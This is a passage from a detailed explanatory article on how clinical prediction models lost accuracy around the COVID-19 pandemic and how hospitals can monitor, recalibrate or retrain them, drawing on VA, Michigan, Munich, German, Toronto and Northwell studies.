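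The VA also uses the score to judge its own care. One quality measure is the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Kolla and colleagues calculated a version of this measure for three years. The last two rows of this table combine their figures with the PPV for each year.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
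| High-risk veterans with a palliative care visit | 2.89% | 2.61% | 2.76% |
| False positives among those with a visit | 61.2% | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Visit rate, high-risk veterans who had the outcome | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Visit rate, high-risk veterans who did not | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The measure barely changed, but a growing majority of the veterans counted in it did not go into hospital or die within 90 days. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, told HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that this could mislead policymakers into believing that care was stable or improving. He recommended pausing such measures when they become invalid, instead of using them to decide funding or evaluate performance.

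In both 2018 and 2020, about 6% of the high-risk veterans who went on to have the outcome received palliative care, compared with about 2% of those who didn't. Staff were choosing between the two groups as well as before. The share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% because there were more high-risk veterans who didn't have the outcome. The figures don't support the interview summary's further claim that this rise is a sign of misallocated resources.

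The order of events also makes it hard to blame the scores. Kolla and colleagues counted a veteran's first palliative care visit in a calendar year but used the score from the end of December, so nearly all the visits must have come before the score. Parikh himself noted that a veteran can need palliative care without going into hospital or dying within 90 days. A veteran can also have a high score without needing palliative care, because some veterans score high due to serious mental illness or frequent admissions and have no life-threatening disease.

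The measure can change when care does not, which is a real flaw. If each group's visit rate had stayed at its 2018 level, the shrinking share of true positives would have lowered the measure from 2.89% to 2.73%. The actual figure for 2020 was 2.76%. A medical center could therefore appear to be giving slightly less palliative care while treating both groups exactly as before. Comparisons between medical centers could also mislead if their outcome rates differ.

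### Falling precision with a steady death rate

PPV can also fall when the outcome hasn't become rarer. Two studies from a university hospital in Munich tested models that predict death in hospital after surgery. The models were research tools that no clinician relied on. The death rate was about 1% both before the pandemic and during its first wave, so a change in prevalence can't explain the results.

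Both studies use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity, so the AUPR summarizes a model's PPV across all levels of sensitivity. A model that ranked patients at random would have an AUPR of about 0.01 here, the same as the death rate.

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on 102,666 operations from 2014 to 2019 and tested them on patients from January to March 2020, then on patients from April and May. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, but the average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The AUROC of the best models, which combined several others, fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 in the first wave, but their AUPR fell by about two thirds.

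The PPV can fall sharply while the AUROC changes little. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients die, and that a threshold flags five of them along with 3% of the survivors, or about 30 people. The PPV is 5 out of 35, or 14%. If sicker patients arrive and 6% of the survivors now score above the threshold, the PPV falls to about 8%. The same increase of three percentage points at every threshold would lower the AUROC by only about 0.03, because the extra false alarms are a small share of the 990 survivors.

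The Munich patients did change in this direction. The earlier study, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, shows that emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases in the first wave, and that more patients had severe illnesses before surgery.

Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving recent data more weight, training only on the latest six months, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. Unsurprisingly, none of these methods prevented the decline, since even the newest records came from before the pandemic.

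The size of the decline is uncertain because only 22 patients died in April and May. Testing 269 models doesn't reduce that uncertainty, since all of them were tested on the same 22 deaths. The baseline average AUPR of 0.22 may also have been unusually high. On a larger set of patients from before 2020, the models' average AUPR was 0.12, which would make the drop to 0.07 much smaller.

In the earlier study, how much the model's performance appeared to decline depended on the measure. The main model used gradient boosting and was trained on pre-pandemic data. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell by about half in the first wave, from 0.144 to 0.074. But at the threshold the researchers had chosen, its positive predictive value (PPV) fell only from 8.6% to 6.7% (plausible range 3.9% to 10.5%), and its sensitivity was 77%, compared with 72% before. A hospital using that threshold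 might not have noticed any difference.

The researchers then added the first-wave patients to the training data and retrained the model. On patients from the following four months, the retrained model had an AUPR of 0.052, while the original had recovered to 0.150. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early. That may be right, but the first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, which seems too few to cause such a large difference. The team also tuned each model's settings separately, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, their suggestion to run the old and new models side by side for a time and compare the results is sound.

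### Choosing a measure for each use

For a model that predicts only hospitalization, Kolla and colleagues recommend positive predictive value (PPV) and the false positive rate, because false alarms lead to unnecessary interventions. PPV is easier to interpret. In the VA, PPV fell by 4.0 points while the false positive rate rose by only 0.3 points, because that rate divides the false alarms by more than 5 million veterans without the outcome.

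For a VA program with 500 places, the fall in PPV means that about 71 participants would go on to have the outcome instead of 91. Managers need this figure to decide whether the program is worth its cost. To judge whether the model has become worse at finding high-risk veterans, they can look at its sensitivity rather than its PPV.

Kolla and colleagues recommend monitoring sensitivity when a mortality score decides who is offered palliative care, since the main danger is missing someone who needs it. A quality measure based on high-risk patients should come with the outcome rate in that group, so managers can tell a change in care from a change in the patient mix.

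The AUROC is a poor way to detect that a model is getting worse, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* tested seven kinds of model that predicted kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission to VA hospitals, and all seven kept their ability to rank patients over time. PPV is more informative but can be slow to measure when the outcome is rare. At Munich's first-wave rate of 11 deaths a month, a hospital would need many months of data to distinguish a real fall in PPV from chance, and a disruption like that of spring 2020 could be over by then.

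## The Michigan infection model: a small loss, mostly from the data pipeline

In July 2020, three months after the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts, researchers there began running a different risk model on live patient data. It predicts which inpatients will become infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhea, often after a course of antibiotics. Over the next year, the model ranked patients almost as well as it had on the previous year's records. The small loss in ranking came from differences in how the data reached the model, while the passage of time pushed the scores up. Models at two German hospitals also kept their ranking through the pandemic. In a set of rebuilt sepsis models, the steepest fall followed a change in diagnosis codes in 2015.

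### A year of live scores that nobody acted on

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs covering medications, diagnoses, test results, vital signs and the hospital units where the patient has stayed. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Each day it estimates the chance that a patient will test positive later in the stay.

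The live test ran from July 10, 2020, to June 30, 2021, and covered 26,864 stays of at least three days. The patient tested positive in 188 of them (0.7%). Only the researchers saw the scores, so the predictions could not affect patients' care.

Michigan's researchers normally work from a research database, which receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too slow for a live model, so the team built a second pipeline that delivered medications, vital signs and patients' locations within eight hours.

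The live results differed from the previous year's in both the year and the data pipeline. To separate the two effects, the team waited until the research database had caught up, extracted the 2020–21 stays again from there, and ran the same model on them. The gap between these results and the live ones reflects the pipeline, since the patients are identical. The rest of the change from the previous year reflects changes in patients and care.

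| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The total loss in AUROC was 0.011, which splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but the live data pipeline more than canceled that gain. However, all these differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The total change could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056, and the pipeline's effect was not statistically significant either.

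The first year is also an awkward baseline because it includes the spring of 2020. The model performed much better in March 2020 than in March 2021, and its monthly AUROC was generally higher during the pandemic than before it. Ötles and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that stricter precautions against infection meant fewer patients caught the bacterium in hospital. More of the recorded cases would then have been infections that patients brought with them, which are easier to predict because the model does not also have to predict who will be exposed. The year from July 2018 is a cleaner baseline because it ended well before the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.794, so the loss by 2020–21 was still only 0.011 on research data and 0.027 on live data.

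### Higher scores and more false alarms

The pipeline accounts for most of the loss in ranking but not in the Brier score, so the study's summary is only partly right to attribute the performance gap primarily to the pipeline. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 otherwise). It worsened by 0.026, and 0.023 of that came with the change of year.

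More than 99% of patients had no infection, so the Brier score here mostly measures how much risk the model predicted for uninfected patients. A score of 0.163 means that a typical patient's highest predicted daily risk was about 40% (0.40 squared is 0.16), and the rise to 0.186 means that this risk went up to about 43%. Predicting 0.6% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.006. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration "fair", which is generous, although they designed the model to rank patients and used each patient's highest predicted risk of the stay.

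When scores rise and the threshold stays fixed, more uninfected patients cross it. The team had set the threshold using scores from 2018–19. At that threshold, the PPV fell from 3.6% in 2019–20 to 2.6% in the live year, even though infections were slightly more common. A hospital acting on the flags would have treated 38 patients as high-risk for each true case, up from 28. This is a larger practical change than one would expect from the 0.011 drop in AUROC.

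### How the same patient got different inputs

For the 2020–21 stays, the team could compare every input in the two versions of the data. About 77% of the inputs differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days.

Some of the differences arose because staff keep changing the record. Doctors cancel or revise medication orders, so the start and end dates in the research database may not match those the live model received. The marker that labels a blood result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Staff may also correct a patient's home county or body mass index during a stay. Other differences came from software faults. Both pipelines received the same location codes from the health record but processed them differently.

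To find out which differences mattered, the researchers took the live data from the first five months, when the AUROC was 0.769, and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the version from the research database. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC to 0.787, compared with 0.774 for current medications and 0.772 for locations. Replacing the vital signs lowered it slightly, to 0.766. The medication history made the largest difference because the live system had to assemble each patient's past 90 days from two sources, the research database and the live feed for days that had not yet reached it.

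The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 days. Scores from the two versions differed by at least 0.5 in 46 stays, and 41 of those included many days affected by these failures.

A hospital can fix most of these problems, unlike a change in its patients. The Michigan team replaced medication orders with records of the doses nurses gave, which change less later. It also recommended using the same code to process locations in both pipelines. *Validation is not enough* argues that tests on past records are a poor guide to later reliability, because a model in use becomes tied to workflows and documentation that keep changing. Michigan's experience supports that account of the cause, but the effect on the model's ranking of patients was small.

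The hospital began using the model for live alerts in late 2022. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.822 on patients admitted in 2021. But infections barely changed, from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient days. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic linked to the infection, fell by 16%, mainly because pharmacists used the model's flag to decide whose medications to review. Alerts asking clinicians to order extra handwashing had much less effect. Of 17 clinicians interviewed, 6 said they tended to ignore the alerts and 10 could not remember what the alerts said. Tang and colleagues found it far harder to fit the model into clinical work than to build the data pipeline.

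### Three conditions at two German hospitals

Models for other conditions also kept their ability to rank patients by risk. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined models for delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, the health software company whose models they were studying.

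The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, using records up to 2017 in Nürtingen and from 2017 and 2018 in Bad Oeynhausen. They then ran the six models unchanged on later patients, up to 2021. This was a simulation on past records, so no clinician received an alert. In earlier work, the same group found that its models' average AUROC fell only from 0.948 on past records to 0.942 in live use.

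None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC between any two years. The largest drop from the first test year to the last was 0.014, for delirium in Nürtingen. Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen, mostly among patients with high predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen. It remained stable for kidney injury at both hospitals.

The Nürtingen sepsis model also flagged more patients every year. The last row of this table shows the model's highest possible PPV, which assumes that it flagged every patient with sepsis.

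| Sepsis model, Nürtingen | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients flagged | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Highest possible PPV | 14% | 11% | 8% | 10% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged 45% more patients. The rise had begun by 2019, before the pandemic, but the pandemic may have added to it, since the largest jump came between 2020 and 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the rise to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. But records also grew longer in Bad Oeynhausen, where the sepsis model flagged between 12.5% and 12.8% of patients every year.

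The study concludes from decision curve analysis that the models remained as useful as before. This method counts the cases a model finds and subtracts the false alarms, with each false alarm weighted according to the threshold. At the Nürtingen sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, a false alarm counts for about 1/36 of a case found, so five extra false alarms per 100 patients would cancel out just 0.14 correct alarms. That weighting makes sense if missing sepsis is very dangerous and checking a patient takes little effort, but it doesn't account for alert fatigue.

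The very high AUROCs may also overstate the models' performance. The team scored each patient at discharge, when the record was complete, because the diagnosis codes it used for sepsis and delirium do not show when the condition began. It removed inputs that obviously revealed the diagnosis, but testing at discharge can still inflate a model's score, as happened with the Epic sepsis model. The German results show that the models could still recognize these conditions from a full record, which is easier than giving early warning.

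### Rebuilt sepsis models and the 2015 code change

The imitation sepsis models in *AI Gone Astray* showed much larger losses, all before the pandemic. The researchers built them from input lists that two companies, Epic and Dascena, published. Epic's list has more than 40 items, including diagnoses, while Dascena's has only age and six vital signs. For each list, the team trained a logistic regression and a neural network on data from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010, then tested both models on later patients.

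| AUROC | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
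| Dascena inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The models with Epic's inputs lost 0.08 and 0.20 in AUROC, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for those with Dascena's. In October 2015, the hospital had switched its diagnosis codes from the international ICD-9 system to its successor, ICD-10. A model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. When the team removed all the diagnosis codes and retrained, the neural network's final AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.671.

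The code change explains much less of the logistic regression's decline, since that model lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Part of the neural network's collapse may come from how the team rebuilt its inputs. The appendix lists only new codes for diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, chronic lung disease and chronic kidney disease. If that list is complete, these inputs were blank for every patient in the training data and began to fill in only after the switch. A neural network's output can be unpredictable when an input that never varied during training starts to vary. A hospital or supplier that matched the old codes to the new ones would have avoided this problem. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked Epic's exact list of codes.

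The outcome changed as well. The study dated sepsis partly by when doctors ordered antibiotics and took samples to test for infection. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples in the first hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after arrival. Some of the remaining loss may therefore reflect a change in testing habits rather than in the disease.

### What made some models sturdier

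A model seems to hold up better when its inputs are measurements of the patient's body that staff keep taking. The Dascena imitations relied on vital signs and lost relatively little performance, and the Deterioration Index, which also uses vital signs, ranked COVID-19 patients as well as earlier ones. Ward nurses measure pulse and breathing every day, even in a pandemic, whereas Penn's cancer outpatients could go months without a blood test. Inputs that record clinicians' decisions, such as the antibiotic orders in the Epic sepsis model, are riskier because those decisions can change.

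However, a model does not need a short list of inputs. The Michigan infection model used 8,070, and only 116 changed significantly in frequency between the two years. Most of those concerned medications and hospital units, including some units the hospital had created for COVID-19 patients. With so many inputs, a change in a few may have little effect on the total score.

A stable definition of the outcome may matter just as much. *AI Gone Astray* also trained models to predict death in intensive care and stays of at least three days, using the same inputs for both. Between the first and last periods, the AUROC for death rose from 0.745 to 0.777 for the neural network and barely changed for the logistic regression. For length of stay, it fell by 0.07 to 0.10. The definition of death stays the same even if hospitals change when they discharge patients. The German results fit this pattern,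 since the condition whose calibration held was kidney injury, which the team identified from laboratory values. To test whether the larger number of kidney cases explained the difference, the team shrank the dataset and made the condition rarer, and the calibration still held.

The type of model can also matter. In the Munich study of deaths after surgery, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, the gradient boosting model's AUROC recovered from 0.914 in the first wave to 0.944 in the second and stayed there. The neural network's rose to 0.958 and then dropped to 0.899.

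A model whose performance declines little over time can still perform worse than others. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared several methods of training models to keep performing well over time. Maximin's performance declined the least over eight years, but it also had the lowest worst-case AUROC, at 0.731, because it gave every input a small weight, including the useful ones.

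### How far publication bias distorts the picture

Several of these studies cite the Michigan sepsis pause as their example of what can go wrong, but they give different figures. *Emerging algorithmic bias* gives a 43% increase in alerts, while Cabanillas Silva and colleagues say the alert rate more than doubled. Both figures come from the same count at 24 hospitals, but the first is for the number of alerts and the second is for the share of patients with one. Press coverage can also make one dramatic failure stand for many. MIT News quotes STAT's finding that small changes in data can cause accuracy to "plummet over time", which describes one of the four main imitations in *AI Gone Astray* much better than the other three.

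Researchers and companies, on the other hand, want their models to look good. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Far more values fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 than a smooth distribution would produce, and too few fell just below. Some researchers probably reanalyze their data or pick their best result to get past a round number. This can make drift look worse than it is, because if a model's published AUROC was too high from the start, an ordinary result on new patients will look like a decline.

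Studies that find little change in a model's performance do get published. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes an infection model for rehabilitation patients whose AUROC stayed at about 0.708 when researchers trained it on data from before the pandemic and tested it on patients from 2020 to 2025. But nobody knows how many similar results, or how many failures, hospitals have left unpublished.

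The best check on this bias is *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023), which chose its outcomes without knowing which predictions had failed. It covered 242 common diagnoses, procedures and abnormal test results in the records of 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year, the study trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. It counted a shift if the newer model was clearly better, by more than 0.01 in AUROC.

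The researchers found shifts in 98 of 1,010 comparisons. In 2020, when they tested all 242 outcomes, 62 shifted, or about a quarter. In earlier years, under 5% did, and some of those shifts came from changes in how data were recorded. For example, laboratories adopted a new formula for kidney function around 2018, and models trained to predict low results under the old formula seemed to fail. When the researchers combined the results from both formulas into one outcome, the old and new models performed equally well.

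The pandemic therefore made outdated models much more common, but about three quarters of the outcomes showed no clear loss in ranking even in 2020. The data came from insurance records, not live hospital models, and a test based on AUROC would miss problems such as the extra sepsis flags in Nürtingen.

Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients for whom the older model did worse, and found at least one in 93% of the comparisons. This result is less concerning because the search could use the outcome to define a group, such as people in their late forties who went on to receive a cancer diagnosis. A hospital could not have identified those patients when the model made its predictions.

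## The Toronto shift detector: how monitoring can catch a failing model

Only some models failed during the pandemic, so a hospital that runs dozens of them needs a way to find the ones that have gone wrong. Hospitals have long relied on complaints, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, argue that complaints should be the last resort, because busy staff have to spot the problem themselves and may then stop trusting the model. Researchers in Toronto tested an alternative, a program that signals when a model's recent predictions differ from earlier ones and that works without data on patients' outcomes.

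### Inputs, outputs or outcomes

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) divides monitoring methods by what they track: a model's input data, its predictions, or how well those predictions match what later happened.

Inputs are available immediately, and sometimes counting them is enough to reveal a problem, as with Penn's missing blood tests. But a model may have thousands of inputs, most of which hardly affect its predictions. The Michigan infection model has 8,070. If the hospital tested each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, it could expect about 400 alarms each time it ran the tests, even if nothing had changed.

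A model's predictions are as quick to collect as its inputs, and there are far fewer of them. An input that barely affects the predicted risks can't shift their distribution much, so tracking predictions filters out many irrelevant changes. Some failures leave the predictions looking normal, though. If fever stops being a sign of bacterial sepsis but just as many patients have fevers, a sepsis model will produce the same spread of scores as before, even though many of them are now wrong.

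Only outcomes can show directly that a model has become less accurate. Guan and colleagues write the test as

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

Here m is a performance measure such as the AUROC, f is the model, D_t is the recent patients, D_val is the patients used to validate the model, and δ is the largest drop in performance the hospital will accept. The drawback is that the hospital must wait for outcomes, which took six months for Penn's model and 90 days for the VA's, and takes longer if the outcome is rare.

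### When a useful alert looks like a mistake

Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of a model's accuracy, because staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. If nobody acted, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Staff then start responding to every flag and prevent half of the 40 expected deteriorations among flagged patients.

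| | Nobody acts | Staff respond to flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The model made the same predictions in both cases, and in the second it helped 20 people, yet both measures got worse. If staff later tired of the alerts and stopped responding, the measures would recover, and the hospital might conclude that the model had improved.

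*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem in a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. When clinicians trust the model, they follow up more often with the patients it rates as high-risk, which can keep those patients out of hospital.

One solution is to judge the model only on patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is safe. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less. This distorts measures such as the AUROC. A hospital can still track calibration if clinicians choose whom to treat using only the predicted risk and other recorded information, or if any unrecorded reasons distort the results by the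 same amount over time. In the second case, the error cancels out when the hospital compares one month with another.

Neither condition is easy to check. A doctor who treats a patient because she looks gray is using information that may not be in the record. If doctors do this more often in a crisis, the second condition fails too.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a detector that avoids these problems by not using outcomes. Their data covered 143,049 patients admitted to general internal medicine wards at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto between January 2010 and August 2020. The patients' average age was 68.

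The model they monitored is a neural network that processes a patient's record as a sequence of days. Its 91 inputs cover laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details. Every 24 hours, it estimates the patient's chance of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. The team trained it on admissions up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020, so no clinician acted on the predictions. Its AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infectious diseases but only 0.75 for a group of mainly palliative care patients.

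The detector uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Guan and colleagues write the two possibilities as

H0: P1(X) = P2(X)  versus  H1: P1(X) ≠ P2(X)

where P1 and P2 are the distributions behind the two sets. The test calculates a distance between the sets, δ(P1, P2), and signals a shift if the distance exceeds a threshold ε.

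In Toronto, X was the model's predictions instead of the raw records. The team ran both groups of patients through a network trained on the first group and compared the results. It measured the distance by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a function k that scores how similar two patients' predictions are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, a new patient is as similar to an old patient as two old patients are to each other, and the terms cancel. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 both within each group and between the groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.6) = 0. If the similarity between the groups drops to 0.5, the result rises to 0.2.

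Chance alone produces small distances, so the threshold has to allow for them. The usual method is to mix the two groups, split them at random many times, and record the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the shift is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Toronto team chose its combination of methods by testing several on records it had altered, for example by adding random noise.

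### Which shifts were harmful

The researchers then tried the detector on known differences between patients. It detected no shift between men and women, but it did detect shifts for patients under 65, which were larger in younger groups, and for patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, but the reverse was not true.

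The detector found no shift after two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, in February 2015. It did find shifts at another hospital, which had changed how often it ran two other blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots).

The detector only shows that predictions have changed, despite the word "harmful" in the study's title, so the team had to check the outcomes to find out whether the changes did harm. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases, and the D-dimer change lowered it by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. The margins of error for these figures come from training the model five times, so they do not account for the small number of patients that some groups may have contained.

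Whether a shift counted as harmful could also depend on the measure. When the team moved the model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC rose by 0.07 for patients under 65, but its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. For patients aged 65 or over, the AUROC fell by 0.05. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both kinds of hospital. The gain at community hospitals was slightly larger, at 0.05, when the initial training used only community patients.

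### The pandemic in Toronto

The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they did find shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, when they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. Averaging over a longer period can hide a few abnormal weeks, so a detector with too long a window could miss a crisis like this one.

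The team also used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings included a stricter significance level of 1%, a sample of 1,000 admissions for each test, and an allowance for delays in recording deaths.

Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic, this approach raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That is implausibly large. Even if the retrained model had reached 0.87, the study's best reported result for any diagnosis group, the unchanged model would have scored 0.43, worse than chance. Nothing else in the study suggests that its performance fell so far, so the figure may be a misprint. The team also appears to have chosen its settings using the same 18 months on which it measured the gain, which would inflate the result. Retraining probably helped, but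 the study doesn't reliably show how much.

### A control chart for the sepsis alerts

A hospital could have detected a change as large as the one in spring 2020 with much simpler methods, such as a control chart. This tool from industrial quality control tracks one number over time, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. If the number is stable and follows a bell curve, only about 1 in 740 points will exceed the upper limit by chance.

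The weekly figures that Wong and colleagues collected on the Epic sepsis model at 24 hospitals provide an example. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore

9.03 + 3 × 0.43 = 10.3%

Alerts averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 1,047. The number of patients in hospital is also worth charting, with a lower limit of about 9,850. Bold type marks the first week in which each figure crosses its limit.

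| | Patients in hospital | Share alerting | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight baseline weeks | 10,194 | 9.0% | 921 |
| Limit | 9,850 (lower) | 10.3% (upper) | 1,047 (upper) |
| Week starting day 0 | **9,830** | 9.4% | 921 |
| Week starting day 7 | 8,593 | **10.6%** | 911 |
| Week starting day 14 | 6,861 | 15.2% | 1,042 |
| Week starting day 21 | 6,634 | 20.5% | **1,363** |

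The share of patients with alerts crosses its limit in the week starting on day 7. A hospital would have had that week's figure by day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. The number of alerts does not cross its limit until the week starting on day 21, when Michigan's nurses were probably already complaining. With limits of two standard deviations, a hospital would have detected the rise in alerts a week earlier, but it would also have had many more false alarms.

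The share first rose because hospitals were emptying, not because there were more alerts, so a team that saw only the share could easily have mistaken the rise for a problem with the model.

This exercise also benefits from hindsight, because it uses a calm baseline and a known date for the first case. Eight weeks is too short to measure normal variation precisely, and allowing for that uncertainty, the chance of a false alarm in a given week is closer to 1 in 80 than 1 in 740. The data also pool 24 hospitals, which smooths out much of the variation at each one. A single hospital would probably have needed wider limits, and its signal might have come earlier or later. The chart shows that alerting changed, but not whether the alerts became less accurate.

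A cumulative sum chart is better suited to slower changes because it adds up deviations over time, so a small but persistent error eventually crosses the limit. Feng and colleagues designed one to track calibration and tried it on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signaled a problem during the pandemic when they left the calculator unchanged, but the calculator stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually.

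### What to do after a signal

Some signals call for repairing the data without changing the model. If a software update has emptied an input, staff can restore it. Davis and colleagues recommend that hospitals prepare for planned changes, for example by matching old diagnosis codes to new ones before switching.

If the patients or their care has changed, the hospital can pause the alerts, move the threshold, recalibrate the model or retrain it. In the first weeks, only a pause or a new threshold is likely to be practical, because recalibrating and retraining require data on patients' outcomes. A pause does little harm if the model rarely finds patients before doctors do, as with the original Epic sepsis model. It would do more harm at Stanford, where patients who reached the deterioration alert's threshold had fewer emergencies.

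Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but can silence correct ones. To bring the share of patients with alerts back to 9% in the week starting on day 21, the 24 hospitals would have had to silence more than half of their alerts. This would have done little harm if COVID-19 had simply raised everyone's score, but if the patients really were more likely to have sepsis, many of the silenced alerts would have been correct.

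Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing how the model weighs its inputs. The standard formula is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order. Recalibration therefore can't help if the model ranks patients badly, as Penn's model may have done with seriously ill patients who had no recent blood tests. That requires retraining, which estimates the model's weights again from new data.

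### Models that update themselves

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York. The team built a calculator that predicts whether a patient will survive for 28 days, then ran it on 25,677 later patients. After every 500 new patients, they checked the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed survival rates) on the latest 2,000, and updated the model if the error exceeded 0.03.

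| Method of updating | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Recalibration, changing only a | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Recalibration, changing a and b | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| Re-estimating the model's weights | 0.749 | 0.014 |

Without updates, the predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average. Survival had risen by almost exactly that much, from 77.0% among the earlier patients to 89.1% among the later ones. This explains why changing a single number corrected most of the error. The odds of death had fallen to about 41% of their earlier level, so a predicted risk of death of 50% should have been about 29%. Levy and colleagues chose to change both a and b, partly because this needs fewer patients than re-estimating all the weights.

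The other two types of model gave similar results. For one built from decision trees, the most extensive retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736 and calibrated the predictions no better than changing *a* alone.

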